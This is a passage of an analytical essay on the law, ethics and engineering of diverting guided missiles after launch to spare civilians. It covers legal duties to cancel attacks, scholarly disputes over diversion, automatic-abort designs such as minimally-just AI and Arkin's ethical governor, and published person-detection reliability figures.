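Governments can set stricter limits than the law. A crew whose orders allow no expected civilian deaths must also divert the missile to spare the man beside the artillery officer. A government can relax its own limits at any time, but the legal duty to cancel still applies. Allam and Rose (2026), in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, report that the United States sent no delegation to a September meeting of a multinational group on civilian protection that it had co-founded. According to RecentlyHeard, the Pentagon had cut the staff who prevent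 and investigate civilian casualties by about 90 per cent and was considering restoring up to half of the lost posts.

### Countries outside the treaty

According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. The treaty itself therefore does not bind the two countries that Schmitt and King name as users of the shift cold. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that important air powers are outside the treaty. This raises the question of whether the same rules bind them as customary law, which is practice that states follow because they consider it obligatory.

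Schmitt and King report that most states and most experts think they do. Those experts include the ones who wrote a manual on air and missile warfare from HPCR (2014), a Harvard research programme. The manual has a separate section on precautions in attack. Schmitt and King find the US position unclear on some parts of Article 57, but clear on the general duty to take precautions and on the duty to cancel an attack.

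The US Law of War Manual comes closest to an official American answer about missiles in flight, with a 2016 example of aircrews that redirected a munition. The example describes what crews have done without saying that they must do it. Another Just Security article notes that the 2016 revision covers both precautions that the law requires and extra ones that US forces often take, so the example alone does not show that the Defense Department considers diversion a legal duty. But the example comes directly after the rule on reporting new information or cancelling an attack, which the manual says commanders "would be required" to do. The most likely reading is that a diversion can be one way of meeting that requirement.

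The example is probably still in force. The latest revision the department has announced appears to be that of July 2023, which the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* calls the third since 2015. The Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) identifies the changes as a revised section on assessing information and a new one on verifying targets. Neither replaces the rules on cancelling attacks. The update brings the manual closer to Article 50 by recognising a presumption that people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise.

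### May a crew send a missile into an empty car park?

In the first incident of CCDCOE's scenario, a missile is heading for a building when the command centre learns that it is a home with people inside. The attacker steers the missile into an empty car park nearby. Almost anyone would call that the right decision, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording of the treaty. Article 52 forbids attacks on civilian objects and defines these as everything that is not a military objective, which includes an empty field or car park. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (Van Benthem, 2021) cites the lawyer Yoram Dinstein's remark that the definition makes some things "civilian" that nobody would call civilian in ordinary speech.

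Schmitt and King argue that a diversion continues the original attack and is not a separate one, because the aircraft, the weapon and the people controlling it are the same, and the operator is guiding the weapon away from a point. Otherwise, they say, it would be a war crime to spare civilians by steering a weapon to where fewer are at risk. They find it difficult to argue that a crew would have no obligation to divert if the harm at the target would be excessive and the crew has identified a place where it expects no harm or significantly less.

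The legal scholar Adil Haque thinks they reach the right result for the wrong reason. In Just Security's *The “Shift Cold” Military Tactic*, he imagines an operator who launches a missile at a lawful target, then steers it mid-flight at a beloved cultural leader to demoralise the civilian population. The weapon and operator are the same there too, and the missile also moves away from its original target, but the redirection is plainly illegal. If redirecting the missile merely continues the attack, the rules on attacks still apply, including the ban on aiming at civilians. Haque thinks a shift cold is justified by where the missile is sent.

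Haque proposes that a diversion made solely to spare civilians ends the attack. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and an operator who diverts a missile into a car park to spare nearby civilians is not acting against the adversary. Haque compares the operator to the pilot of a crippled jet who gives up his mission and tries to crash where the fewest people live. The pilot is not attacking the place where he crashes, but he must still choose it carefully. Haque holds that the operator must too, because the duty to minimise harm also governs how an attacker ends an attack.

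CCDCOE treats the same diversion as cancelling one attack and starting another, because the operator knowingly chose a new place for the explosion. It distrusts Haque's test because the test depends on motive, and an attacker could too easily excuse violence by claiming a good one. On CCDCOE's own reading, the attacker had to cancel the strike on the house but appears to have broken the ban on attacking civilian objects by diverting the missile. CCDCOE suggests that a legal defence for the attacker or a narrower definition of civilian objects might resolve this conflict, but it doesn't work out either.

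Haque's account fits the car park case best because it explains why the operator did right without excusing the attack on the cultural leader. But Haque admits that the account has weaknesses. If violence is an attack only when it is directed against the adversary, the rules on attacks don't cover a missile fired at civilians out of sheer cruelty either, and some other body of law has to forbid it. He also accepts that the two duties may really conflict, in which case lawyers would have to decide which takes priority.

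Planners can sometimes avoid the dispute by choosing an alternate impact point that is itself a military objective, such as an unoccupied corner of the enemy base under attack, which is not a civilian object under any of these readings. If no such place is within reach, an empty car park is still far better than an occupied house, and it is hard to imagine a prosecutor pursuing an operator for choosing it.

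### Fewer civilians, friendly troops or a better target

Suppose 12 people are in the house, and the only other place the missile can reach is a street with three people in it. Read literally, the proportionality rule seems to forbid diverting the missile there, because hitting the street brings no military advantage to weigh against three deaths. Schmitt and King would allow the diversion, and would normally require it, because it does significantly less harm. Haque reaches the same result by arguing that the rule limits the harm an attacker may do in pursuit of an advantage, so it does not apply when the operator seeks none. The operator must still minimise harm, so diverting the missile to the street becomes unlawful once he knows he could reach an empty field.

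By the CCDCOE's reasoning, sending the missile into the street is harder to justify than sending it into the car park, because the new attack would endanger people as well as break the ban on attacking civilian objects.

A different problem arises if a friendly patrol unexpectedly walks up to the target and the missile can only be sent to a place where it will probably kill civilians. Schmitt and King would apply the proportionality rule by weighing the military advantage of saving the patrol against the expected harm to civilians at the new impact point. They reject a simple head count because the law has always treated protecting one's own forces as an especially high advantage. This gives a commander considerable discretion, though presumably not enough to kill 30 civilians to save two soldiers.

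Haque agrees that proportionality must apply here, since otherwise an operator could save a few soldiers on a routine mission by sending the missile at a crowd. But on his theory the diversion ends the attack and no new one begins, so it isn't obvious why a rule about attacks still applies. He answers that the rule also covers how an attacker ends an attack, and that the operator must weigh the civilian harm against the military advantage of ending it. This is sensible, but the treaty doesn't spell it out. Schmitt and King's explanation is simpler here, because they hold that the attack never stopped.

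The switch to a more valuable target is the easiest of the four cases to judge. In another of Haque's examples, an operator learns mid-flight of a more important military target surrounded by many civilians, and steers the missile there although she expects far too much harm. This is illegal whether it counts as a new attack or as part of the old one. Haque complains that Schmitt and King's words about the same aircraft and the same weapon would also fit this case, but they were describing diversions meant to avoid harm and would hardly defend this one. Even if the new target had no civilians near it, the operator would have to verify in the seconds left that it was military.

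### The trolley problem

In the trolley problem, a puzzle in moral philosophy, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. Haque notes that a shift cold closely resembles this case. He thinks sending the missile towards significantly fewer innocent people is permissible and probably obligatory.

According to Haque, when an operator has launched a missile and still controls it, letting it continue is morally comparable to harming the people it hits. The operator is therefore choosing between harming more people and harming fewer. This differs from the tram case, where some people hesitate because a passer-by who does nothing only lets five people die, whereas one who pulls the switch kills somebody.

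Haque finds the morality simpler than the law, because a car park has no moral right not to be hit, and saving lives is good whether or not it brings a military advantage. But the missile case differs from the tram case in that staying on course to a military target brings some military advantage, whereas hitting a side street brings none. Haque expects the difference in civilian harm to outweigh that advantage in the typical case, when the diversion spares many more people than it endangers. It might not if three people are near a rocket launcher that is firing on a town, and two are in the only street the missile can reach. Diverting the missile would then kill two people instead of three, but leave the town under fire.

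### When the target survives

Haque also points out that the attacking force may try again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile would kill six civilians at its target, but the crew diverts it to a street where it kills two. If a second strike a week later kills five civilians, the total is seven, one more than if the crew had not diverted the first missile. If there is only an even chance of a second strike, the expected total is 4.5, which is below six, so the diversion is still worthwhile.

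The proportionality rule may not prohibit this. It refers to the harm expected from "an attack", so the planner of the second strike would apparently weigh only the five deaths expected from that strike against the value of the target, leaving out the two people already killed in the street. Each decision could then be lawful even though the total harm exceeds what the target was worth.

This is a weak reason to leave a missile on course, as Haque recognises, because deaths from a second strike are avoidable, while those a few seconds away may not be. Before striking again, planners can wait for the target to move, choose a smaller weapon or call off the attack. The crew at Grdelica had such a choice and released a second bomb anyway. A commander who approves a repeat attack should count the people already harmed by the first, even if the law does not require it.

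### Does the law require weapons that can be diverted?

Article 57 requires planners to take feasible precautions in their choice of weapons. If a drone carries both a Hellfire and a JDAM, and either would destroy the target, the ability to divert the Hellfire is a reason to prefer it. It is seldom the main reason, because the Hellfire's much smaller warhead would spare more people in most strikes, whether or not anyone tried to divert it. In cloud, the crew may lose the laser, and the advantage of being able to divert the missile could disappear.

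Commanders can prefer a divertible weapon and still follow the US doctrine that they should not count on an abort. If a strike would be acceptable with either of two weapons even without an abort, choosing the divertible one has little downside.

A duty to buy such weapons is much harder to find. Article 57 regulates attacks, and what is feasible in an attack depends on what the force has. An air force that owns only JDAMs breaks no rule by using them with care, and the law does not ban even unguided bombs as such. Article 36 of the same treaty does apply to procurement, but it requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful, not whether a safer one is on sale. Oddly, a government that never buys divertible weapons therefore gives its crews fewer occasions to break the duty to cancel.

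The standard can rise, however, because, according to CCDCOE, what counts as feasible changes with time and experience. If weapons with data links become ordinary equipment, a planner who has them but drops JDAMs on a crowded town instead will need a good reason, such as a shortage or heavy jamming.

Buying them also creates the risk that an enemy could get into the link. In another incident in the scenario, two states fight for control of a missile by hacking, and it crashes in a residential neighbourhood. CCDCOE argues that feasible precautions could include protecting the missile's control system against hacking, though it concedes that no explicit state practice supports this yet. If the argument is right, a force that fields a divertible missile must do what it realistically can to stop anyone else from taking control of it.

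## How could a weapon turn away without its operator?

A computer can take over some or all of the operator's work in a post-launch abort. In the simplest system, software monitors the video and warns the operator when somebody enters the target area. A more automated system starts the abort itself unless the operator overrules it. In the most automated system, the weapon turns away on its own and nobody can overrule it. The last two are automatic aborts because neither requires a human command.

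### Which delays does each one remove?

A warning saves the time an operator would spend finding the person, but doesn't shorten any other delay. The software also needs time, so an operator who would have spotted the person at once may gain nothing. The warning helps an operator who is looking at the wrong part of the screen, and the experiments on attention suggest that this happens often.

An automatic abort removes the time a human takes to respond. It also removes the satellite delay if the computer is on the missile or the drone. Software in a ground station in Nevada gets the same late picture as the crew and sends its commands through the same satellite. A computer inside the missile avoids the satellite link, but it needs a seeker that produces a picture, and an ordinary laser seeker detects only the laser spot. For a laser-guided missile, the computer could be on the drone that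 fired it. The drone already carries the camera and often the laser, so it could move the spot without contacting the ground.

The agile missile from the earlier example needs 2 seconds to shift its impact by 40 metres, and its satellite link adds 0.75 seconds each way. Suppose software detects a person in 0.5 seconds, and a warned operator responds in 2 seconds instead of 2.5 because he doesn't have to search.

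| Arrangement | Time to impact needed to divert | Time to impact needed to overrule the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive operator, no software | 6.0 s | – |
| Software warns the operator | 6.0 s | – |
| Ground computer aborts unless overruled | 4.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Onboard computer aborts unless overruled | 2.5 s | 6.0 s |
| Onboard computer aborts alone | 2.5 s | Impossible |

The override is of limited use because the operator needs 6 seconds to overrule the computer, as long as he would need to abort the strike himself, even if the computer waits until the last moment before turning. If a bystander appears 4 seconds before impact, the onboard computer can still divert the missile, but the operator's objection would arrive too late. The override therefore makes no difference in the final seconds, when the computer's speed matters most. Making the computer wait for the operator's consent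 would solve this, but it would then be no faster than a computer that only warns him.

With 15 seconds left, the operator has time to override the computer. It can signal that it is about to divert the missile, and he can reply that the newcomer is another fighter. But Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, would deny users an override when obeying them endangers other people.

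### Software that only warns

A company announcement carried by ASDNews (2017) describes Kestrel, software for the Australian forces' small drones. It detects small moving objects in live video, including people in difficult terrain. The company says this lets operators keep a wide view and still find more of what they are looking for. This is similar to the job of the second observer suggested earlier, although detecting movement does not reveal who is moving.

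*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes Athena AI, another Australian product, which is meant to do more. The software looks for non-combatants, protected symbols and signs of surrender or injury, and alerts the operator that he is not allowed to target that person or object. It also displays its confidence and the probability of blast damage. Lawyers, philosophers and other specialists helped produce a 70-page legal and ethical framework for it, which the team reviews every six months. One of the paper's six authors works for Athena AI's maker, so the account is not independent.

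Stephen Bornstein also claims in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge* that a government laboratory tested Athena with joint terminal attack controllers. Civilians and protected people changed roles during the exercise, and he says the controllers' decisions were faster and more lawful. The reported result is encouraging, but Bornstein is selling Athena and is summarizing a test that someone else ran.

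University researchers found less benefit. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues filmed 24 short scenes in which a stranger holding a weapon, a camera or a phone approaches a friendly soldier. Military cadets watched the scenes on a computer and clicked a mouse if they wanted to shoot. Some scenes had correct labels imitating those of a system such as Athena, some had false labels and some had none. The team tested 54 cadets, then changed the films and tested 27 others. Neither the correct nor the false labels had a significant effect on the cadets' choices.

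The researchers limit that finding to simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. The experiment also didn't test what missile crews seem to find hardest, which is noticing a person while concentrating on something else, because every cadet was waiting for somebody to appear. A label that adds little to a decision about a visible person could still be useful if it makes an operator look at the edge of the screen.

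### Minimally-just AI

Jason Scholz, another of the authors of the Athena article, had earlier helped to devise an abort that needs no operator. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call it minimally-just AI, or MinAI, because the machine decides as little as possible. It works in four steps:

1. People choose the target, and the weapon receives it from outside.
2. The seeker examines the area the weapon will affect, and software looks for a protected object or behaviour that nobody expected there.
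3. If the software recognises one, the weapon disobeys the order to strike and follows a failsafe instruction.
4. The system logs what it did, so that people can review it and establish who is accountable.

The list of protected things is short: symbols such as the red cross, protected locations, signals of surrender (including electronic beacons), and anything *hors de combat* (out of the fight). The software doesn't have to recognise all of these by sight, because planners can store the positions of hospitals, schools and religious sites in the weapon beforehand.

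A MinAI weapon that turns away disobeys only its operator, because its designers built it to turn away. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) makes the general point that such a machine refuses its user, not its developers.

The word "unexpected" is there to deal with deception. If an enemy paints a red cross on an ammunition store, the planners may investigate and conclude that the store is a lawful target. The weapon should then ignore the cross, because people have already considered it. Planners therefore have to program the weapon with what they expect to find around the target, as well as the target's location. The explosion will probably destroy any copy of the log inside the weapon, so investigators may have nothing to read unless the weapon transmits the log before impact.

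Galliott and Scholz want governments to share the code and training images, which would make MinAI cheaper for poorer countries and let more testers look for its weaknesses. They also accept that adding it to an existing weapon would require a new legal review under Article 36. *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (Galliott and Scholz, 2020) includes fail-safe management among its ethical guidelines. Their chapter *The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons* appeared in the 2021 book *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Oxford University Press).

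### Arkin's ethical governor

Galliott and Scholz contrast MinAI with a far more ambitious design, the ethical governor, which the American roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech developed for robots that can propose attacks themselves. It is named after the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

When the robot proposes to fire, the governor turns the sensor data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It checks these against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if it would breach any of them. It also blocks any attack that the mission's rules do not positively require. If the attack passes both checks, the governor tries different weapons and release points to find the combination that does the least damage. Finally, it compares that damage with the target's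 military importance on a scale of one to five.

Arkin's team demonstrated this in a simulator, with invented values for the weapons and the damage limits. In one scenario, a drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings and allowed the attack, although it might kill the people in the taxi.

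A MinAI weapon could not make the second decision, because it cannot weigh a taxi against a convoy. It can only withhold a strike that people have ordered, whereas the governor assesses whether a strike is permissible and then helps plan it. The two systems also intervene at different times. In these demonstrations, the governor acted before the drone released a bomb, so it could cancel an attack but not divert the bomb if the taxi arrived after release.

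The governor's wider task makes it harder to build. Schieman argues that following the laws of war would require a machine to apply very different kinds of rules, interpret words whose meaning shifts, and reason about the situation as a whole. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies classification as the crucial problem, such as recognising that a civilian has joined the fighting. Arkin's design assumes that other software can classify people accurately. Musandu (2014), in *Humanitarian Algorithms*, worries instead that the governor would block so many legitimate attacks that no armed force would want it.

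Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the Pentagon would use his design. In his slides for a 2014 conference, posted by the American defence industry association NDIA, he wrote that the use of AI to reduce ethical infractions "does not yet appear anywhere" in the military.

### A passenger train has no red cross

Galliott and Scholz list several real incidents that AI in weapons might prevent. One is a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crossed, as happened at Grdelica. But their list of protected things would not have stopped that bomb, because a passenger train does not normally carry a protective symbol, the bridge was not a protected site, and the passengers had no way to surrender.

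Designers could add trains to the list. If a computer in the bomb had recognised the train within half a second, the bomb would have had 6.5 of the seven seconds left to turn. The sluggish bomb in the earlier example would then have moved about 106 metres off its path, compared with about 50 with an attentive crew.

Most bystanders are harder to put on a list because they are ordinary people in ordinary clothes. Suppose a commander has approved a strike on two fighters loading a lorry, and a third person walks up. A computer might be able to detect that people are present, that one of them is unexpected, or that he is a civilian, which are very different abilities.

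Detecting people means picking human shapes out of a picture. That is enough when the target is a bridge or an empty building, because anyone who appears there is unexpected. Detection alone is useless beside the lorry, because the weapon would turn away as soon as it detected the fighters it was sent to attack.

To detect an unexpected person, the computer needs a record of who was there before. The simplest method is to count people. If the commander approved a strike on two people and the seeker now finds three, the weapon diverts. But if one fighter leaves as a neighbour arrives, the count is still two. Following each person would solve this unless someone walked out of sight behind the lorry. The missile would also have to match the people in its own picture with those the drone had been following, probably from a different angle.

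Judging whether someone is a civilian is a different kind of problem, because the picture may not contain the answer. In the Australian experiment, the researchers told the cadets that civilians in the area carried weapons, so a rifle did not identify an enemy. An unarmed man may also be a soldier. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article on military ethics, argues against treating reliability as one simple measure. That objection applies here because software could be very good at finding people but very bad at telling which side they are on.

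An automatic abort can avoid most of that judgement if the commander decides before launch that the weapon should divert for any unexpected person. This fits the legal presumption that a person of doubtful status is a civilian. But the weapon would also divert if the unexpected person were another fighter, and it would abandon some strikes that would have been lawful despite the bystander. Small children largely avoid the difficulty, because their appearance is usually enough to show that they are civilians. Musandu proposed in 2014 that a missile should abort by itself if the supposed bomb-planter it is attacking turns out to be a toddler, a case that MinAI's published list would not cover.

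### A failsafe has to land somewhere

A failsafe in most machines stops everything, but a missile in flight can't stop, so its failsafe has to specify what happens to it. Detonating the missile early scatters fragments over anyone below. Disarming the warhead still leaves a heavy object falling at high speed, and may leave live explosive for someone to find later. Steering to another impact point is often better, but only if that point is empty and within reach.

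One weapon in service already has such a failsafe. The Storm Shadow is a European cruise missile that nobody can redirect after launch. As it nears the target, it climbs and uses a heat-sensitive camera to confirm the location. If it cannot find the target, it diverts to a crash point to prevent collateral damage, according to UK Defence Journal. The presence of people does not trigger this automatic abort, so the missile still dives if it finds the target with a bus stopped beside it.

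A missile that is still cruising can divert to a crash point several kilometres away, but if a child appears in the last seconds of the dive, the missile can no longer reach that point. The agile missile in the earlier example can shift its impact by 90 metres with 3 seconds left, by 40 metres with 2 and by only 10 metres with 1. A failsafe for civilians who appear late therefore needs a series of alternate crash points, progressively closer to the target, and a rule for choosing between them.

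The weapon also has to check that the alternate point is still empty. Suppose it finds one unexpected person at the target and three at the alternate point. A weapon that compared the two numbers would be choosing whom to kill, which MinAI is supposed to leave to people. Planners could avoid this with a fixed rule that the weapon diverts only if the alternate point looks empty. Under that rule, it would continue towards five bystanders at the target if one person was standing at the alternate point. That is a bad result, but the commander could foresee it and choose a different rule or weapon before launch.

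False alarms matter for the same reason. If the software mistakes a painted sign for a red cross, the missile comes down somewhere nobody wanted to attack, whereas if it overlooks a real red cross, the missile does what an ordinary missile would have done.

### What existed by 2026

By 2026 the cost of computing was no longer the main obstacle. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that object-detection programs now run on small, inexpensive computers, and that manufacturers are building some of these computers into drones. They also report that Ukraine installed target-recognition software on drones in 2023, which helped the drones strike oil refineries and military sites up to 2,000 kilometres inside Russia. A separate Ukrainian system, Avengers, identifies 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in drone footage. Schwarz (2025) writes in *On the new demise of ethics* that reports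 of autonomous weapons with AI in the field were beginning to multiply, though such reports do not establish how much the weapons do by themselves.

In *New global frictions drive push to AI world*, Powell describes a trial in Britain in which Australian, British and American scientists shared software for detecting tanks and other vehicles from drones. The trial tested object recognition and did not involve aborting an attack.

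Most of this software is designed to find targets. Vision software labels only the kinds of object it was trained to recognize, so a program trained on tanks may treat a woman standing beside one as background. Developers can also train it to detect people, but somebody then has to decide what the weapon should do when it detects them.

None of these accounts documents a fielded weapon that turns away because it has detected a bystander, although an armed force could have one without announcing it. The Storm Shadow can turn away, but not in response to detecting a bystander. Athena AI does something like detecting bystanders, but it leaves the decision to divert to a person, even though its developers started from the ethics of MinAI.

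### Attacks that continue after the link is lost

Some onboard recognition makes it impossible for a human to abort an attack. With terminal guidance, the operator marks a target on the screen and the drone's computer follows it using the drone's camera until impact. The drone can finish the attack even if jamming cuts the radio link or it flies so low that a hill blocks the signal. Armed forces want this because drones often lose their link close to the target.

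The last part of the flight is also when a bystander most needs someone to be watching. A drone that travels at 20 metres per second and loses its link 400 metres from the target flies for another 20 seconds. The operator in the missile example needs less than a third of that time to abort, but without the link he has no picture and cannot send a command.

A drone could abandon the attack whenever it loses the link, but then an enemy could stop the attack with a jammer. If the drone continues regardless, it cannot spare a civilian who arrives late. A compromise would be to continue unless the computer detects an unexpected person, which would extend MinAI's list of what a weapon must not attack. An automatic abort is easier to justify here than on a missile with a working link, because it would not override an operator who might judge better. A drone that can climb away also has more choice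 about where to come down.

Until drones have that function, an operator using terminal guidance should treat marking the target as releasing a bomb that nobody can divert.

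## How reliable would an automatic abort be?

An automatic abort can fail by missing a bystander, or by diverting the weapon when no bystander is there. Engineers measure both errors in software that detects people in images. Recall is the share of the people present that the software finds, and a false alarm is a detection where there is nobody. Armed forces rarely publish these measurements for weapon seekers, so most of the public evidence comes from small drones, many built to find missing hikers.

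### Finding people from the air

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested YOLO11n, a small and widely used detection program, on thermal pictures from HIT-UAV, a public collection taken by drones flying 60 to 130 metres up. The program found 54.5 per cent of the people and raised about one false alarm in every seven pictures. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) reports that a person seen from the air covers a few tens of pixels or fewer.

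Venkat and Anjali, whose company funded the work, kept whole stretches of recording out of the training data. Pictures taken seconds apart are nearly identical, so a program trained on one has in effect been trained on the other. A weaker detector of their own found 32.7 per cent of people when they used the collection's standard division into training and test pictures, but only 12.3 per cent when they kept the recordings apart. They call this comparison exploratory, but it is a good reason to ask how a high score was obtained.

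*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors on colour pictures from two search-and-rescue collections. In clear daylight, the detectors found 75 to 79 per cent of the people in HERIDAL, which shows wilderness from high up, and 88 to 89 per cent in SARD, which shows actors playing injured or lost people, seen from lower-flying drones.

On HERIDAL, Venkat and Anjali got only 45 to 53 per cent with YOLO11n. They tested the program only on pictures from places that were not in its training data, and they shrank each picture from 4,000 pixels across to 800. Most people are roughly 32 to 96 pixels across in the originals, but only about 6 to 19 in the shrunken pictures. Both differences probably lowered the score. Another small detector, in *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (2026), found 41 per cent of people in drone pictures,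 and about 43 per cent of its detections were wrong.

| Test pictures | Size of most people | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal (HIT-UAV) | A few tens of pixels or fewer | 54.5% | 0.14 per picture |
| Colour, new places (HERIDAL, shrunk) | About 6–19 pixels across | 45–53% | 0.87–1.68 per picture |
| Colour, full size (HERIDAL) | About 32–96 pixels across | 75–79% | Roughly 1 detection in 10 |
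| Colour, lower flights (SARD) | About 32–96 pixels across | 88–89% | 0.04 per picture (one detector) |
| Drone pictures, including crowds | Small | 41% | 43% of detections |

Detectors can do much worse in real searches than in tests. Venkat and Anjali report that another team ran a detector with 84 per cent recall on the HERIDAL dataset over 18,759 frames from the search for a missing woman. It produced no useful lead, labelled bushes and rocks as people, and missed members of the search party.

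### Small figures, bad light and a fast-closing camera

A person who covers only a few pixels has no visible face, hands or outline, and looks much like a rock or a bush. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of the field, lists one dataset in which most people are between 2 and 32 pixels in size. Thermal cameras help because people often stand out against a natural background, especially in low light or shadow (*Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion*, 2026). They help less when the ground is about as warm as a person.

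Clothing and movement greatly affect whether software detects a person in colour pictures. Venkat and Anjali filmed a person who stayed still in earth-coloured clothes, in the open, by a tree or half under branches. From 60 metres or higher, the person was among YOLO11n's 16 highest-scoring candidates in at most 7.5 per cent of pictures. When the same person wore a bright vest, that figure reached up to 100 per cent from 90 metres. The clips were few and came from one site, but a bystander could easily be someone in a brown coat resting beside a wall.

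Software can find people under trees if it has time. Venkat and Anjali cite a drone that found 38 of 42 hidden people by combining thermal images taken along its path. The people had to keep still, and the drone flew 35 metres up at about one metre per second, which is slower than any missile can fly.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani also added simulated darkness, smoke, dust and blur to their pictures. In the darkest version, equivalent to dim dusk, none of the three detectors found anybody. On 300 real night pictures, a detector trained on daytime pictures found 2 of 759 people, though these were city scenes unlike its training pictures, so darkness is not the only explanation. The heaviest simulated dust cut recall on HERIDAL to between 7 and 10 per cent, which matters if an earlier explosion has filled the street with dust. Even the mildest motion blur cut recall there to 11 per cent or less.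 Motion blur reduced recall less on SARD, where the blur was much shorter relative to the size of the people.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that these failures give no warning, because a screen with no detections looks the same whether the street is empty or the software has missed the people in it. Darkness is at least easy to measure, so a weapon could check the light level and report when it is too dark for its detector to work. The planners would still have to decide beforehand whether the weapon should then strike or divert.

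A camera inside a missile also has to recognise people from far away. If the missile flies at 300 metres per second and needs 2.5 seconds of warning, like the onboard system in the earlier examples, the camera has to pick out a person from 750 metres. At that distance, a view 5 degrees wide covers about 66 metres, less than the 80-metre width of the lethal circle. If the picture is 640 pixels across, a person half a metre wide covers about five of them. Doubling the angle brings the whole circle into view but shrinks the person to two or three pixels.

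A person grows quickly in the picture from a camera on an approaching missile. The YOLO11n arrangement that did best from 117 metres had a walking person among its 16 best guesses in 92 per cent of pictures at that distance, but in only 4 per cent from 9 metres. A seeker would have to detect people across a wide range of sizes within seconds. A camera on the launching drone avoids this problem because its distance from the person hardly changes, but it may be several kilometres away.

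Public data can't show how well a real seeker would do. Armed forces may have sharper sensors and millions of private training pictures, which would raise recall, but vibration, smoke and steep angles could lower it, so the drone results are neither an upper nor a lower limit. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* illustrates how reliability depends on conditions and users with the example of a rifle, which may hardly ever jam in a laboratory but jam often in a sandy desert, and less often there if a trained marine keeps it clean. An abort tested over open farmland would need another test before anyone relied on it in a town.

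### A thousand launches

Suppose, with invented figures, that a force makes 1,000 launches and a bystander appears in 20 of them. Its automatic abort recognises 90 per cent of bystanders and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other launches. That 90 per cent recall is slightly better than the best result in the table. The weapons divert for 18 bystanders and fail to divert for the other two. They also divert in 49 of the 980 launches without a bystander, so 18 of the 67 aborts, or 27 per cent, are justified.

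The share of justified aborts is low because bystanders are rare, not because the detector is especially bad. If bystanders appeared in 200 launches, the same detector would divert the missile in 180 of them and give 40 false alarms, so 82 per cent of its aborts would be justified.

The force in the first case wastes fewer than three weapons for each bystander it spares. That seems acceptable when the target is a parked lorry. A commander with only four missiles left to stop a rocket launcher that is firing on a town may disagree. If the target survives, the force may also attack it again and endanger other people.

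The detector scores each possible person, and the weapon diverts only if a score reaches a chosen threshold. A commander who wants to waste fewer weapons can ask for a higher threshold. On HERIDAL, Venkat and Anjali found that a stricter threshold cut false alarms from 1.68 to 0.87 per picture, but also cut recall from 53.1 to 45.1 per cent. If the 1,000 launches followed the same proportions, false aborts would fall from 49 to about 25, and the number of bystanders spared from 18 to about 15. The commander would see the 24 saved weapons in his stocks, but might never learn about the three more bystanders left in a weapon's path.

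A commander may also get more false alarms than he asked for. When Venkat and Anjali fixed YOLO11n's threshold at one location, the false-alarm rate at new locations was 1.7 to 3.4 times the target. A force that tuned its weapons to a 5 per cent rate on a training range could therefore get 8.5 to 17 per cent abroad. That would waste 83 to 167 weapons, and many commanders would turn the function off.

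The example also assumes that the weapon has to recognise only the bystander. If two fighters are standing beside a lorry and the weapon diverts when it counts three people, it has to find all three. If it has a 90 per cent chance of detecting each person, it finds all three 73 per cent of the time, but this falls to 16 per cent with the 54.5 per cent that YOLO11n achieved on thermal images.

Software that examines several pictures can do better than these single-picture figures suggest. If each look were independent and had a 54.5 per cent chance of detecting a person, five looks would find 98 per cent of people, though the chance of at least one false alarm would rise to about half. Real looks are not independent, because a bush that resembles a person usually still resembles one a moment later. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring a detection to persist across pictures. Venkat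 and Anjali found that adding a short memory across pictures to their own detector cut false alarms from 0.20 to 0.11 per picture. But waiting for confirmation uses up time in which the weapon could be turning.

### Fighters who want the weapon to turn away

If fighters learn what a weapon avoids, they may try to prevent strikes by displaying a red cross or staying close to civilians. Galliott and Scholz proposed MinAI, in which the weapon can only withhold an ordered strike. They anticipate the false use of a red cross and reply that it is perfidy, which Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids.

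This reply is weak because a treaty will not deter many people who expect a missile strike, and Galliott and Scholz concede that many actors ignore the law. They may also have relied on the wrong article. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by such deception. Painting a cross on a roof only to avoid being hit more probably breaches Article 38, which covers misuse of the emblem. The act is unlawful under either article, but it would still make the missile miss.

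Their better reply is that the weapon reacts only to unexpected things, so a false cross that planners have already investigated will not stop it. The rule doesn't help if fighters unroll a cross after launch, but they seldom know that a missile is coming and would have well under a minute to act. Telling a weapon to ignore a cross is also risky, because if a real ambulance pulls up beside the building, the weapon has to distinguish the ambulance's cross from the false one.

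Galliott and Scholz also suggest checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross to identify anomalies. That could take hours or days, which is too late for the strike the weapon has just aborted, but it can stop the trick from working again in the same place, especially if the weapon has transmitted a log of its sensor data.

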